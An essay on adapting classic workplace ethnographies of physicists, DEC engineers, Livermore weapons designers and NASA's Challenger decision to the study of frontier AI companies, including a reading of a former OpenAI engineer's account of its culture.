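# Ethnographies of engineering firms and weapons laboratories as templates for studying AI labs

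## The four studies and why they are proposed as models

Ethnography is the study of a group's way of life through long, close contact with its members. Anthropologists first practised it mainly in small communities far from home. By the 1970s a few of them had begun to study scientists and engineers in rich countries, and sociologists were doing similar work inside companies. Four books from this line of research, published between 1988 and 1996, describe particle physicists, engineers at an American computer company, nuclear weapons designers, and the NASA managers and engineers who approved the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

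Researchers could take the same approach to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. People at these companies decide how to test a new model, which results should worry them and when to release it. Outsiders learn about those decisions largely from what the companies choose to publish. An ethnographer would want to see how staff reach them, including who speaks in meetings, which problems people call serious and which ones nobody raises. Little research of that kind exists on these companies, so researchers could use the older books as templates for new studies.

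### What an observer can record

According to *Institutional Obstacles to Ethnographic Observation in Engineering Industry*, ethnographers choose a setting of everyday activity, negotiate access and gather material there, usually by some mix of watching, recording and interviewing. Their central technique is participant observation, in which the observer "participates in the daily life of the people under study", according to the classic definition by the sociologists Howard Becker and Blanche Geer. The participation can be modest. In *I Prefer the Map*, a 2020 prize lecture, Traweek, who had studied physicists for decades, recalls helping to organise the cables that linked a detector to a computer.

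Another episode from the lecture shows the benefit of this. Traweek had written about the physicists' taste in defining topics, designing devices and making sense of data, and she showed the essay to some experimentalists. They agreed that it was accurate but found the tone strange, because it implied that good thinking could take some other form. One of them patiently explained that he had to go over this with students all the time, and returned the essay with his corrections in red ink.

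If a survey had asked these physicists whether the description was correct, they would have said yes. The survey would not have shown that one of them mistook an outsider's account of his group's habits for a student's flawed attempt at the right answer. It is hard to write a question that would reveal this, because people outside the group don't know to ask it, and people inside don't think of their way of reasoning as one option among several.

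Like most ethnographic evidence, the episode also has the weakness of reaching the reader through one person. Nobody else can rerun the conversation, and Traweek chose which conversations to report. Ethnographers address this partly by collecting years of notes from many informants and partly by letting the people they describe respond. Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who studied the weapons designers, ends his book *Nuclear Rites* with fourteen pages of comments by nine of its subjects, according to a review by Yee (1998).

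### The four books

*Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (Traweek, 1988) is about the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) in California and KEK, the Japanese national laboratory for high-energy physics. The book focuses mostly on SLAC, as the Los Angeles Times article *‘Beamtimes’ a Look at Little World of Studying Big Ideas* pointed out when it appeared. Traweek did the research in the 1970s and 1980s, and it also included Fermilab, near Chicago, according to the column Science Musings (1992). In the interview *Searching for how Epistemic Power is Made, Appropriated, Circulated, and Challenged* (Traweek, Kaşdoğan and Fortun), she says that she moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area in 1971 and started working at SLAC before she decided to study it. Physicists there wrote the letters of recommendation for her graduate applications.

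In *Engineering Culture*, Kunda (1992) studied the engineering division of a large American high-tech corporation, which he calls Tech. He did the fieldwork before submitting the research as a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Engineering culture* (1987). He watched everyday interactions and company rituals, held long interviews, and collected the texts in which managers set out what the company stood for.

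Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996) is about the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. He arrived in Livermore in 1987, in his third year as a graduate student, according to his Institute for Advanced Study essay *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*. He told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that he lived with laboratory employees for two years, in three different houses, but MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) gives the length of his stay as two and a half years.

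There is also some disagreement about Gusterson's method. Yee writes that secrecy made his study a book of interviews rather than participant observation. That seems right about the design work, which went on behind a fence, but Gusterson took part in a great deal outside it. He went to a different church each Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams.

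The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the decisions behind the Challenger launch after the shuttle broke apart on January 28, 1986, so she could not observe them directly. She used a method she calls historical ethnography, which reconstructs a past group's everyday understanding from documents and interviews. *The Challenger Launch Decision* first came out in 1996. The enlarged edition (Vaughan 2015) is 620 pages long and has an appendix on the method.

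| Study | Site | Fieldwork | Access | Central finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traweek, 1988 | SLAC, KEK and Fermilab | 1970s and 1980s | Worked at SLAC first, then observed with physicists' support | Physicists who think of their work as free of culture train newcomers into a strong one |
| Kunda, 1992 | Engineering division of "Tech" | Before his 1987 thesis | Observation on site, interviews, company texts | Managers try to shape what engineers believe and feel, and engineers often notice |
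| Gusterson, 1996 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | From 1987, about two years | Interviews, and life with employees outside the fence | Secrecy, training and nuclear tests help designers to live with their work without fear |
| Vaughan, 1996 | NASA before the Challenger launch | None on site | Documents and interviews after the accident | Staff came step by step to accept signs of a fault, without misconduct |

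Only Traweek and Kunda could watch people do the work that their books are about. Gusterson and Vaughan had to find other ways to study it, Gusterson because the work was secret and Vaughan because it was in the past. Anyone who hopes to study an AI company may well be unable to watch the work either, which makes those two books more useful as guides to method than a purist about fieldwork would expect.

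### Three uses of a template

A study can serve as a model in several ways. For example, a researcher may copy its method of gathering evidence. When a company admits no outside observers, the obvious method to try is Gusterson's, which was to get to know the staff where they lived and spent their free time.

A researcher may also borrow a study's concepts without its method. Kunda's main concept is normative control, which means directing people's work by shaping what they believe and feel, rather than relying only on orders, rules or pay. Someone could look for normative control at an AI company by interviewing former employees, without spending a year observing work there.

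The remaining use of the old findings is as a baseline. Suppose an ethnographer reports that engineers at an AI company work seventy hours a week before a major release, sleep in the office and feel flat when it is over. Gusterson described all of this to Caldicott as routine for weapons designers in the weeks around a nuclear test. The comparison doesn't explain the behaviour, but it shows that the behaviour can occur without AI.

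A study can serve one of these uses and fail another. Vaughan's best-known concept, the normalization of deviance, describes how a group gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards. It is easy to apply elsewhere, since any organisation with written standards can drift from them. Her method is hard to reuse because it relied on the large body of testimony and engineering documents that a presidential commission made public when it investigated the Challenger accident. A private company that has not been through such an inquiry has little reason to open its files to a sociologist.

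Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance is harder to apply to an AI company than to NASA. She knew which of NASA's accommodations had ended in disaster. A researcher who sees an AI company relax a safety threshold this year does not know whether the staff are getting used to more risk or have correctly learned that the old threshold was too strict. The two can look the same to someone in the meeting, and a researcher who already has the concept in mind will be inclined to see normalization of deviance.

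The columnist of Science Musings thought Traweek was at her best describing the path from graduate student to postdoc to group leader, and the competition for time on the machines. He thought her theories were dubious, especially her claim to find sexual imagery in the names and workings of the equipment. A reader who agrees with him can still use her account of the career path as a baseline without accepting her theories.

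Kunda's book is a weaker baseline than its reputation might suggest, because it provides no scale for comparing one company with another. Its descriptions, interview excerpts and company texts are good evidence that a form of control existed and of how it felt to work under it. But a claim that staff at an AI company believe in its mission more than Kunda's engineers believed in Tech would rest on a judgement about two sets of anecdotes from different decades.

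### Why reach for old studies at all

A simple alternative would be to study AI companies directly instead of going back to the 1980s. Some scholars have studied industry first-hand, and the best picture of their progress comes from an August 2026 review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). It covers 161 peer-reviewed papers on responsible AI, the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and the like. The review included only papers that reported evidence from people who work on AI in industry, so it left out those that only proposed or tested a tool. The search covered work from 2018 to August 2025. It found no papers from 2018, two from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

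Most of this research consists of asking people questions. Of the papers, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops (some combined methods). Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches and questions people while they work. Even the evidence of change over time tends to come from interviews. In one of the reviewed studies, a researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and interviewed them again in 2023, when they said that the industry now took AI ethics more seriously.

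They may well have been right. But Deng and colleagues also report that people who recognise such values do not always prioritise them in daily work, and they worry about "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but change no decisions. Interviews are poorly suited to detecting either problem. An engineer can truthfully say that her company has a review board, but someone who sat in on the board for a year would know whether it had ever stopped anything.

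The review contains little about frontier AI developers. Most of the papers concern predictive or traditional machine learning, such as systems that score or classify, and Deng and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the findings apply to the companies that build large generative models. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places to study next, because the speed and stakes there may produce distinct organisational problems. They call for ethnography and for longitudinal research, which follows the same people over a long period. They concede that access is a serious constraint and suggest that a researcher might sometimes have to become part of the organisation.

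The review covers scholarly papers on responsible AI up to August 2025, so it excludes journalism, memoirs, employees' own essays and anything more recent. It would probably also exclude a study of how engineers at one of these companies plan a training run or win computing time from a rival team, if its author never framed it as a study of responsible AI. Traweek's book would have been hard to classify under that heading too. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them a close view of the industry, though not of the four companies they name. Their evidence supports the claim that academic researchers have seldom studied frontier AI developers at length, but it doesn't show that outsiders know nothing about them.

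Gusterson told MIT News in *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* that he went to Livermore partly because he thought anthropologists should extend their field to institutions of power in the West. Companies that build frontier AI are surely such institutions by now, so the same reason applies to studying them.

Such work takes a long time. Gusterson published his book nine years after arriving in Livermore. Kunda took five years just to get from thesis to book, and Traweek's book came out well over a decade after her first job at SLAC. An ethnographer who entered an AI company in 2026 and kept Gusterson's pace would publish in 2035, when the company's products and staff would have changed many times. Researchers will presumably find ways to report sooner. In the meantime, the old books offer finished accounts of how technical organisations work from the inside, and readers have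 had decades to criticise them.

Kunda and Vaughan have both had time to revisit their arguments. In the revised edition of *Engineering Culture* (2006), Kunda added a conclusion that follows the company's later fortunes and reconsiders his argument in light of them. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a decision process much like the one Vaughan had described, and she wrote a new preface about what that meant for her book.

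## How a technology company shaped its engineers' beliefs

Tech grew from a couple of hundred people to tens of thousands at many sites. As it grew, its managers set out to teach everyone the hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company that they credited for its success, according to Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a podcast page about the book. A founder can pass habits on to two hundred people by working alongside them, but in a firm of tens of thousands someone has to write the habits down and teach them.

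Kunda does not name the company, but it was almost certainly the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker in Massachusetts. The psychologist Edgar Schein consulted for DEC for about thirty years and was one of Kunda's two thesis supervisors. In his essay for *Opinions* (Schein, Costas and colleagues, 2015), he recalls that DEC ran boot camps where new employees learned the right way to think, feel and behave. In the next sentence he mentions a student of his who later wrote about culture as a coercive force, and cites *Engineering Culture*.

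### What normative control means

In 1961 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni classified organisations by how they get their members to comply. Prisons rely on force (coercive control), factories mainly on wages (remunerative control), and churches on belief, ritual and the good opinion of fellow members (normative control). Most employers combine remunerative and normative control, with dismissal as a last resort.

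A manager who wants an engineer to fix a fault by Monday can threaten to fire him or offer him a bonus. If he would be ashamed to leave the fault in, she doesn't need to do either, or even to know that the fault exists. This makes normative control attractive in engineering, where a manager often can't tell how long a problem should take or whether someone has really tried.

*A holistic view on the opportunities and threats of normative control*, a literature review from the University of Liège's repository, quotes Etzioni's definition of normative control, which lists its tools: symbolic rewards, esteem, prestige symbols, rituals and norms. Kunda instead defines normative control as the attempt to shape what people believe and feel, so a company can practise it even on staff who see through it. Much of the later argument about Kunda's book depends on this point.

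### Writing the culture down and saying it aloud

At Tech, the process started with speeches, internal publications and training material, in which managers and in-house culture specialists described the company as informal and flexible. They said it had no authoritarian bosses, rewarded initiative and helped people to grow. The same idea appeared in slogans that employees should do what's right and that whoever proposes something should do it. One manager in Kunda's book hoped that employees would end up with the religion without knowing how they had got it.

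A culture like this is hard to rebel against, because the company tells people to use their own judgement. An engineer who ignores her boss to pursue a better design is following the company's slogans. If she works through the weekend to prove her point, she does so by choice, and the company benefits from the extra work.

Texts alone would have had little effect, since engineers could choose not to read them. Tech also had many occasions where people talked about the company in its own terms, from speeches by senior executives to training workshops and ordinary team meetings. Kunda calls these occasions presentational rituals.

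The workshop for newcomers, which people at Tech called bootcamp, shows how such a ritual worked. An instructor from inside the company taught new engineers its culture. She asked them what the word culture meant to them and what they had noticed about Tech, and they supplied a good part of the official description themselves. She added company stories and vocabulary. The talk also covered the less pleasant side of working there, including burnout, which came across as something for each person to watch out for. People made jokes, and the instructor could laugh along with them.

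By the end, each newcomer had heard others of the same rank describe Tech in the approved words, and may have done so too. They did not have to believe the description, but anyone who wanted to dispute it would have had to do so in front of new colleagues and a representative of the company, within weeks or months of being hired. The pressure to agree therefore came from the other newcomers as well as the instructor. Kunda treats these gatherings as small exercises of power for this reason.

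Members both embraced the role and distanced themselves from it. Role distancing, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term, means showing through jokes, irony or detachment that one is more than the part one is asked to play. The same engineer might speak warmly about Tech's openness in a meeting and make fun of the official talk over lunch. Kunda found that members were expected to do both, since they looked naive if they only embraced the culture and looked as if they should work elsewhere if they only mocked it.

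Schein recalls seeing coercive socialisation at DEC, but he also attributes some of this conformity to the departure of people who did not fit. If a company hires a hundred engineers and the thirty who dislike its style leave within two years, an ethnographer who arrives in the third year will meet only the seventy who stayed. They will look well indoctrinated even if the training changed nobody's mind.

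Schein also thinks DEC's culture is best explained as the way young electrical engineers think and act. This is a serious rival to Kunda's account, because it attributes the long hours and the love of technical argument to the occupation and leaves managers only the role of writing them down and praising them. Schein reports that DEC's offices in Finland, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore all felt like its headquarters, which suggests something specific to the company, but those offices presumably employed the same sort of engineer. A study of one company cannot separate the two explanations, but a study comparing DEC with a rival that employed similar people might have done so.

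### Why a joke can leave control intact

Kunda argues that all the irony at Tech did not mean the programme had failed, and his reasons are the most original part of the book.

Tech's official culture valued openness, so an engineer who mocked that culture in a meeting showed everyone how open the company was. He also showed himself and his friends that he wasn't easily fooled, and he could go back to his desk feeling independent while doing the same work as before.

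Peter Fleming and André Spicer extended this idea to workplace cynicism in general. Their *Working at a Cynical Distance* (2003) points out that writers for managers tend to treat cynicism as a defect to correct, while a more radical tradition treats it as a defence that protects a person's real self from the company. It also highlights a third view, in which cynical employees feel autonomous but still carry out the company's rituals. The article *Decaf resistance* describes parody and humour as resistance that requires no sacrifice. *Laughing for real?*, a study of humour in management, argues that managers now use ironic and self-critical humour for their own purposes, which makes an engineer's joke about the company even less of a threat.

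If the theory treats both sincere and ironic staff as under control, it is hard to see what could count against it. I think we can test it by looking at conduct. Irony that supports control should leave working hours, deadlines and turnover unchanged. If the engineers who joke most about a company also go home at five, refuse extra projects or organise against a decision, their irony does not support control. Kunda's evidence fits the pessimistic reading because his engineers mostly joked and kept working, but he did not count hours or follow the jokers to see who left.

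### The cost to engineers, and the staff outside the culture

An engineer who supervises himself has no boss to end his working day, and Kunda describes people at Tech who worked very long hours and sometimes burned out. People there saw burnout both as a sign that someone had failed to manage himself and as proof of how much he had given.

Working at the company also did less visible harm to people's sense of who they were. Someone who switches all day between sincere and ironic talk about the company can lose track of which is the performance. Kunda describes the result as an ambivalent, unstable self, with people unsure even of their own doubts.

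Talking About Organizations goes further and describes Tech as getting the most out of its people "while breaking their lives in the process". Kunda's book does not support a claim that strong. It shows that some engineers burned out and that everyone talked about it, but it gives no burnout rate for Tech or for a more ordinary company for comparison.

Secretaries and other clerical staff had little part in the culture, and temporary workers had even less. Managers told engineers to take initiative and do what was right, but they wanted secretaries to work reliably during set hours. A temporary worker could lose her job at short notice however much she loved the company. Tech relied on pay, rules and the threat of dismissal to manage these groups. In an endorsement of the revised edition, the economist Michael Piore identifies the harm to such excluded workers as one of the book's main subjects.

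This pattern supports Kunda's view that managers used the culture as a tool. If people had absorbed it simply by working in the building, secretaries who had been there for ten years would have absorbed as much of it as the engineers. Managers directed it at the people whose work they could least specify or check.

### The company's decline

DEC lost its market to cheaper, smaller computers and cut tens of thousands of jobs in the 1990s, and Compaq bought what remained in 1998. After this decline, Kunda asked in the 2006 epilogue how relevant managed culture still was. By then many American employers had replaced talk of lifelong commitment with talk of markets, flexibility and short contracts.

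Tech's decline weakens its admirers' claims more than Kunda's. As Kunda recalled in 1995, popular management books had praised the company for a culture that supposedly drove employees to peaks of performance and self-fulfilment. He had claimed only that managers tried to shape engineers' beliefs and that the attempt affected the engineers. The decline also doesn't show that the culture was bad for business, since other makers of the same kind of computer failed too.

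It is unclear how long normative control can outlast a company's success. According to Schein, employees come to treat a founder's values as simply correct because the company keeps succeeding. If he is right, mass layoffs should weaken belief quickly, and where normative control seems to work well, part of the reason may be that the company has not yet had a bad year.

Kunda was no less critical in 2015, when he and Jana Costas contributed an essay to the collection by Schein and colleagues. They describe the management of culture as an organised effort to control employees' behaviour, experience and even their selves. They think staff who notice this effort sometimes resist it, but usually respond with "impotent cynicism". They present this as their experience and moral position, and offer no new data.

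### The case for a strong culture

Many writers on management think Kunda described something good in a hostile tone. The best known are Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, and Terrence Deal and Allan Kennedy, who published popular books on corporate culture in 1982. They argued that people who share a company's values are more devoted, work more productively and need less supervision. In *Collected Papers of Roger Harrison*, Harrison makes the related argument that older methods of management tried to get by with as little personal commitment from workers as possible, whereas a shared mission and high trust release energy that those methods leave unused.

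The argument has force because people want their work to mean something, and a job with close supervision and no purpose is not a neutral alternative. Some scholars also think that employees know what they are agreeing to. In 2004, Patrice Rosenthal described an informed bargain in which staff accept some control in return for the pleasant conditions that come with it. An engineer at Tech who liked her colleagues, chose her own projects and didn't take the speeches seriously might have considered that bargain fair.

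The Liège review brings the two sides together. Its authors searched the literature in March 2022, cut 523 initial hits to 52 articles, and added 27 works from the reference lists to reach 79. They sort these into four camps that were prominent in successive decades:

- Optimists, up to the 1980s, praised strong cultures for commitment and productivity.
- Critics in the 1990s, Kunda among them, warned of totalitarian tendencies.
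- Sceptics in the 2000s doubted that managers could manipulate people so easily.
- Neo-critics in the 2010s objected to newer workplaces that invite staff to be themselves and have fun, and then put their personalities to commercial use.

The reviewers then counted how many works discussed each benefit or danger. Negative attitudes among staff came up in 27, ethical concerns in 26, engagement in 22, psychosocial risks such as stress in 21, and organisational learning in 19. These figures measure what scholars write about, so they don't show whether a strong culture is more likely to engage staff or exhaust them. Quantitative studies were rare before the 2010s.

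The benefits and dangers of normative control often have the same source. The reviewers cite James Barker's 1993 study of self-managing teams as evidence that normative control makes workers more responsible. They also list it among the key works on ethical concerns, because the workers had submitted to a subtler and more powerful form of control. Barker found that the workers' sense of responsibility to each other was itself what controlled them.

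### How to tell persuasion from control

In a *Book Review* of Kunda, Scott asks whether corporate culture is a way of reconciling the goals of companies and employees, a sinister form of mind control, or "vacuous and pious waffle". A room of engineers could repeat the company's values in all three cases.

One belief that could matter at an AI company is that the company must build powerful models because less careful rivals would otherwise build them first. Staff might believe this because they have heard good arguments for it. They might also believe it, or say they do, because doubters lose standing. Asking staff if they hold the belief would do little to show which reason applies.

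A researcher could look at what happens to engineers who openly reject the argument. If they get the same projects and promotions as equally able colleagues who accept it, the company is probably relying on persuasion. If they end up in marginal roles or leave, it looks more like control. The comparison is difficult because dissenters may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and a few well-treated dissenters can serve as proof of openness, much as the jokes did at Tech.

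Another test is whether the belief responds to evidence. If the rivals adopt stricter safeguards than the company's own, people who were persuaded by the argument should become less sure of it. If they stay just as confident, or if everyone changes position in the same week as the chief executive, the argument had little to do with why they held the belief.

Interviews with former employees can help to distinguish sincere belief from display, since the interviewees no longer have to impress their managers. Interviews are less useful for distinguishing persuasion from control, because someone who still believes in the mission five years after leaving may have heard a sound argument or been thoroughly socialised.

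How easily employees can leave matters too. Schein came to the subject through his research on prisoners of war and civilians whom the Chinese communists indoctrinated in the 1950s. He concluded that people who can't easily leave an organisation either adopt its norms on their own or undergo explicit indoctrination. DEC's engineers could resign, so the comparison with prisoners is loose, but unvested shares or a lack of comparable jobs can make it hard to leave.

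### A year at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had co-founded the software company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025. Three weeks after leaving, he published an essay about its culture, *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, July 2025). The essay is detailed and mostly admiring, and an engineer at Tech could have written several of its passages.

| Kunda's category | What French-Owen reports | An explanation without normative control |
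|---|---|---|
| Official culture | Ideas come from the bottom, the best tend to win, and people start projects without permission | Nobody knows in advance which research will work, so detailed plans would fail |
| Talk from leaders | Executives join in regularly on Slack, the company's messaging system | Nearly all work runs on Slack |
| Embracing | He calls an exhausting product launch one of the highlights of his career | He had founded a company and already liked this kind of work |
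| Distancing | A friend joked that the company "runs on twitter vibes" | The joke may be a fair description |

The launch was for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a team of about seventeen built in seven weeks. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to take part. Most nights he worked until 11 or midnight, then got up with a newborn at 5:30 and headed to the office again at 7. On the last night, five of the team stayed up until 4 a.m. to deploy the software. He does not say that anyone ordered this, and writes that they pushed hard "because every week counted".

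French-Owen set his own punishing hours and remembers them fondly, which fits Kunda's account of engineers. But he also says the sprint reminded him of Y Combinator, the start-up programme he had been through years before. He probably brought the habit with him, which fits Schein's point about occupations.

The essay matches Kunda's account less closely on whether the company has a single culture. OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees when French-Owen joined and over 3,000 a year later, when about seven in ten of his colleagues had arrived after him. Tech's managers responded to rapid growth with an organised effort to teach the culture. French-Owen describes no equivalent of bootcamp, and he warns against treating OpenAI as a monolith.

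He attributes the differences inside OpenAI to its history. He writes that it started like Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that built the first atomic bombs. He means that it was a group of scientists and tinkerers working at the edge of what was known, and he does not compare AI to a weapon. The group then accidentally produced a hugely popular consumer app, and later wanted to sell to companies and governments. In his view, the longer people have been there, the more likely they are to see it as a research lab or a non-profit for good. An ethnographer could check this by comparing how staff hired in different years talk about the mission.

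The essay is not enough to show whether OpenAI practised normative control. French-Owen wrote it for the public, under his own name, with thanks to more than twenty former colleagues, and he says the work might draw him back. He may be sincere, but an essay written in those circumstances is also a display of the kind Kunda studied. French-Owen, who calls the essay his "little window" into a big place, includes no notes from meetings and no account from anyone who burned out, disagreed with the leadership or did clerical or contract work.

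Press coverage did not add a second firsthand account. Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, and Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Reflections on OpenAI*, both repeat headcount figures taken from the essay.

His account of safety has the same limit. French-Owen thinks safety gets more attention at OpenAI than critics suppose, with more focus on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons than on theoretical ones such as AI systems seeking power. He adds that most of this work is unpublished, so readers can't check his impression against most of it.

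## How weapons scientists learned to live with their work

Unlike the engineers who designed minicomputers at Tech, the physicists at Livermore had to explain why their work was acceptable. They designed weapons that could kill millions of people, and protesters came to the laboratory's gates to tell them so. Police arrested more than a thousand demonstrators there in 1982, according to Gusterson's Institute for Advanced Study essay.

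Gusterson had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that his curiosity began when the campaign sent him to a high school to debate a Livermore designer and he liked the man. He expected the rest of the laboratory to be right-wing Republicans, but he met people who had protested against the Vietnam War, gave money to environmental causes and went to church on Sundays. When he asked if they had nightmares about nuclear war, they said of course not.

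*Nuclear Rites* tries to explain how thoughtful people with those commitments could design hydrogen bombs and sleep well. Gusterson argues that they learned to through a series of experiences that changed their feelings as well as their beliefs. In a passage posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, an antinuclear organisation in New Mexico, he writes that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements".

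### How many were churchgoers or liberals

Publicity for the book overstated a surprising finding. In 1996 MIT News reported that three-fourths of "the weapons scientists" were active Christians, but Gusterson told Caldicott in 2008 that this was true of about three-fourths of the people he interviewed. In a later TEDx talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he said it was about 70 percent of those he talked to. The University of California Press, which published the book, says only that many were Christians.

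The narrower wording matters because of how he found people. His first contact gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others, and he also met many scientists at church. Recruiting partly in churches produces a sample with a larger share of churchgoers than the workforce has. His informants also included atheists, Jews, Mormons and three Buddhists, according to a teaching page from McMaster University.

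Churchgoing is weak evidence of belief. Debra Rosenthal, a political scientist at the University of New Mexico, interviewed staff at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990). In an extract in LASG's *Community Life*, a young physicist tells her that even the atheists at Los Alamos went to church on Sunday, and she suspected that they were bored.

Descriptions of the scientists' politics vary too. The publisher mentions "a number" of liberals. Gusterson described a mixture of Democrats and Republicans to Caldicott, and said in the TEDx talk that liberals outnumbered conservatives. None of these statements includes a count, but even a few dozen antiwar liberals designing warheads would need explaining.

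### Taking the job

Few of Gusterson's interviewees had set out to design nuclear weapons. When he asked why they had accepted the job after graduate school, they talked about the teamwork, the supercomputers and an atmosphere so relaxed that nobody had to wear a tie. A university professor who had trained several of them told him that his gentler students went to the weapons laboratories and the cut-throat ones became professors. One of the exceptions was the first man he interviewed, who had escaped from North Korea and wanted to help fight communism.

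One former Vietnam War protester had left graduate school when physics jobs were scarce. He reasoned that conventional weapons he designed would actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring war. His case is hard to explain if the laboratory shaped its scientists' consciences, because he seems to have justified the work to himself before he started. Some of the calm that Gusterson observed may reflect who took the job and who stayed, as Schein suspected of the conformity at DEC.

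Others had doubts but kept them private. When Gusterson asked each scientist about the ethics of the work, he repeatedly heard that he was lucky to have found someone who thought about it, since colleagues did not. He concluded that people were thinking about it alone because the laboratory gave them no place to discuss it. Their silence would explain why Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, believed that most employees had never given the matter much thought.

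A less flattering explanation is that people tend to overrate their own scruples, especially when an anthropologist has just asked about them. Researchers can't easily distinguish the two explanations through interviews.

### Learning to rely on deterrence

Deterrence is the theory that a country will not attack an opponent that can destroy it in return. A weapons designer can argue from this theory that building a more dependable warhead saves lives, because it makes retaliation more certain and war less likely. One scientist told Gusterson that he was proud to be saving millions of people by preventing a third world war. The argument also explains why some designers thought it more ethical to work on hydrogen bombs than on napalm, which armies buy in order to use.

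Hugh DeWitt's 1989 article *At Peace With The Bomb* gives an independent account that agrees with Gusterson on the main facts. DeWitt had worked at Livermore as a theoretical physicist since 1957, had never designed a weapon, and became a public critic of the laboratory in the 1970s. He writes that his colleagues would say they worked on nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Most regarded this as sufficient justification for their careers and were unlikely to be troubled by their work.

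DeWitt, however, puts more weight on interests than on culture. The laboratories paid well and offered secure jobs, and their managers had budgets and prestige to protect. People who did not share the managers' view of the Soviet threat did not rise to high positions. Managers therefore didn't need to convert doubters, since they could leave them in junior posts. DeWitt's account better explains why managers lobbied against test bans, while Gusterson's better explains why a physicist who never wanted to be a manager could be calm about the work.

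The argument from deterrence also assumes that whoever holds the weapons will stay rational. Most of Gusterson's interviewees trusted Western governments to do so, but not Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Gusterson also told Caldicott that in the late 1980s and early 1990s most people at the laboratories did not know about Article 6 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to the arms race. When one designer told him that no such commitment existed, Gusterson was so angry that he mailed the designer a photocopy of the treaty.

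### Clearance and daily secrecy

Newcomers needed a Q clearance, the government's permission to see secret nuclear information. According to an extract from Rosenthal in LASG's *Working with Secrets*, regular staff at Los Alamos and Sandia usually got theirs within six months of being hired. Yee writes in a review that Gusterson treats the clearance as a rite of passage, a ceremony that moves someone from one social position to another. Once investigators had approved a newcomer, colleagues could discuss work with him that he could not mention to outsiders.

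He then had to follow security rules throughout the day. At the laboratories Rosenthal studied, closing a safe and leaving the dial on the last number of the combination was an infraction. Sandia could fire an employee for three infractions. A man there told her that when he was working on something highly classified, he had to take the papers with him to the bathroom.

Gusterson thinks secrecy tended to make the scientists a privileged but somewhat isolated elite, give them a sense of loyalty to the group, and get them into the habit of watching themselves.

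Some academic physicists refused to send early copies of their papers to people who did classified research. Secret projects could not go on a public résumé, so the longer someone stayed in weapons work, the harder it became to leave. This gave designers with doubts a strong reason to settle them in favour of the job.

Scientists became loyal more easily when they could talk freely only to each other, and they were loyal to their laboratory more than to the weapons programme as a whole. Bartman (2023), writing for Los Alamos, repeats a joke that a Livermore scientist told Gusterson: "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." Secrecy also excluded families. According to MIT Technology Review, one wife learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson, so she could hardly have questioned his work before then.

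The self-monitoring went beyond documents, and some scientists avoided behaviour that might look suspect, such as going to meetings of peace activists. They therefore had fewer chances to hear the activists' arguments from someone who believed them, although they could still read those arguments in a newspaper.

Gusterson qualifies his account of these effects, noting that the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and that scientists interpreted them differently. Rosenthal's interviews also show that secrecy can't have been enough to make people comfortable with the bomb. All regular staff at the laboratories she studied had to get the clearance, including people who disliked weapons and kept away from them.

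### Keeping feeling out of the work

Designers called a bomb "the device". They talked about collateral damage instead of killing, and said that a nuclear blast carbonized people. But they constantly used birth metaphors. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was called Little Boy, and missiles had "umbilical cords". Gusterson wondered whether the scientists used these metaphors to tell themselves that they were on the side of life. When he asked them, they replied that people use birth metaphors for any creative process.

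They had a point, since physicists who don't work on weapons also speak of the "daughter products" of radioactive decay. The scientists' avoidance of the subject of death is better evidence of emotional discipline, because the work included figuring out how a warhead would injure people in a city. Gusterson describes the scientists as turning the human body into a set of components that interacted with blast waves and flying glass.

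He compares three scientists who had watched aboveground nuclear explosions. One called the result spectacular and had no misgivings. Another found it stunning but had a "very heavy feeling" and doubts about his work from then on. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, although he was no closer and the bomb was smaller. He could discuss weapons in technical terms as well as anyone, but he eventually stopped working on them.

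Three people are too few to show that physical fear turns designers against the bomb. Still, the comparison suggests why moving American tests underground in 1963 mattered. Designers who joined after that watched needles flicker on instruments in a control room and never felt the heat of an explosion, so they had less fear to overcome.

Humour also helped, though the evidence for this is weaker. When Gusterson gave a talk about his research, a hydrogen bomb designer turned up in a loincloth, carrying a goat's head with a rattle inside, and shook it whenever Gusterson made a point. Gusterson took this as satire in which the scientists played the primitives to his explorer. Engineers at Tech mostly joked about the company, but this joke was aimed at the outsider, and it let the designers laugh at the idea that they needed explaining. We can't tell from this whether the man was at ease with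 his work or covering up some unease.

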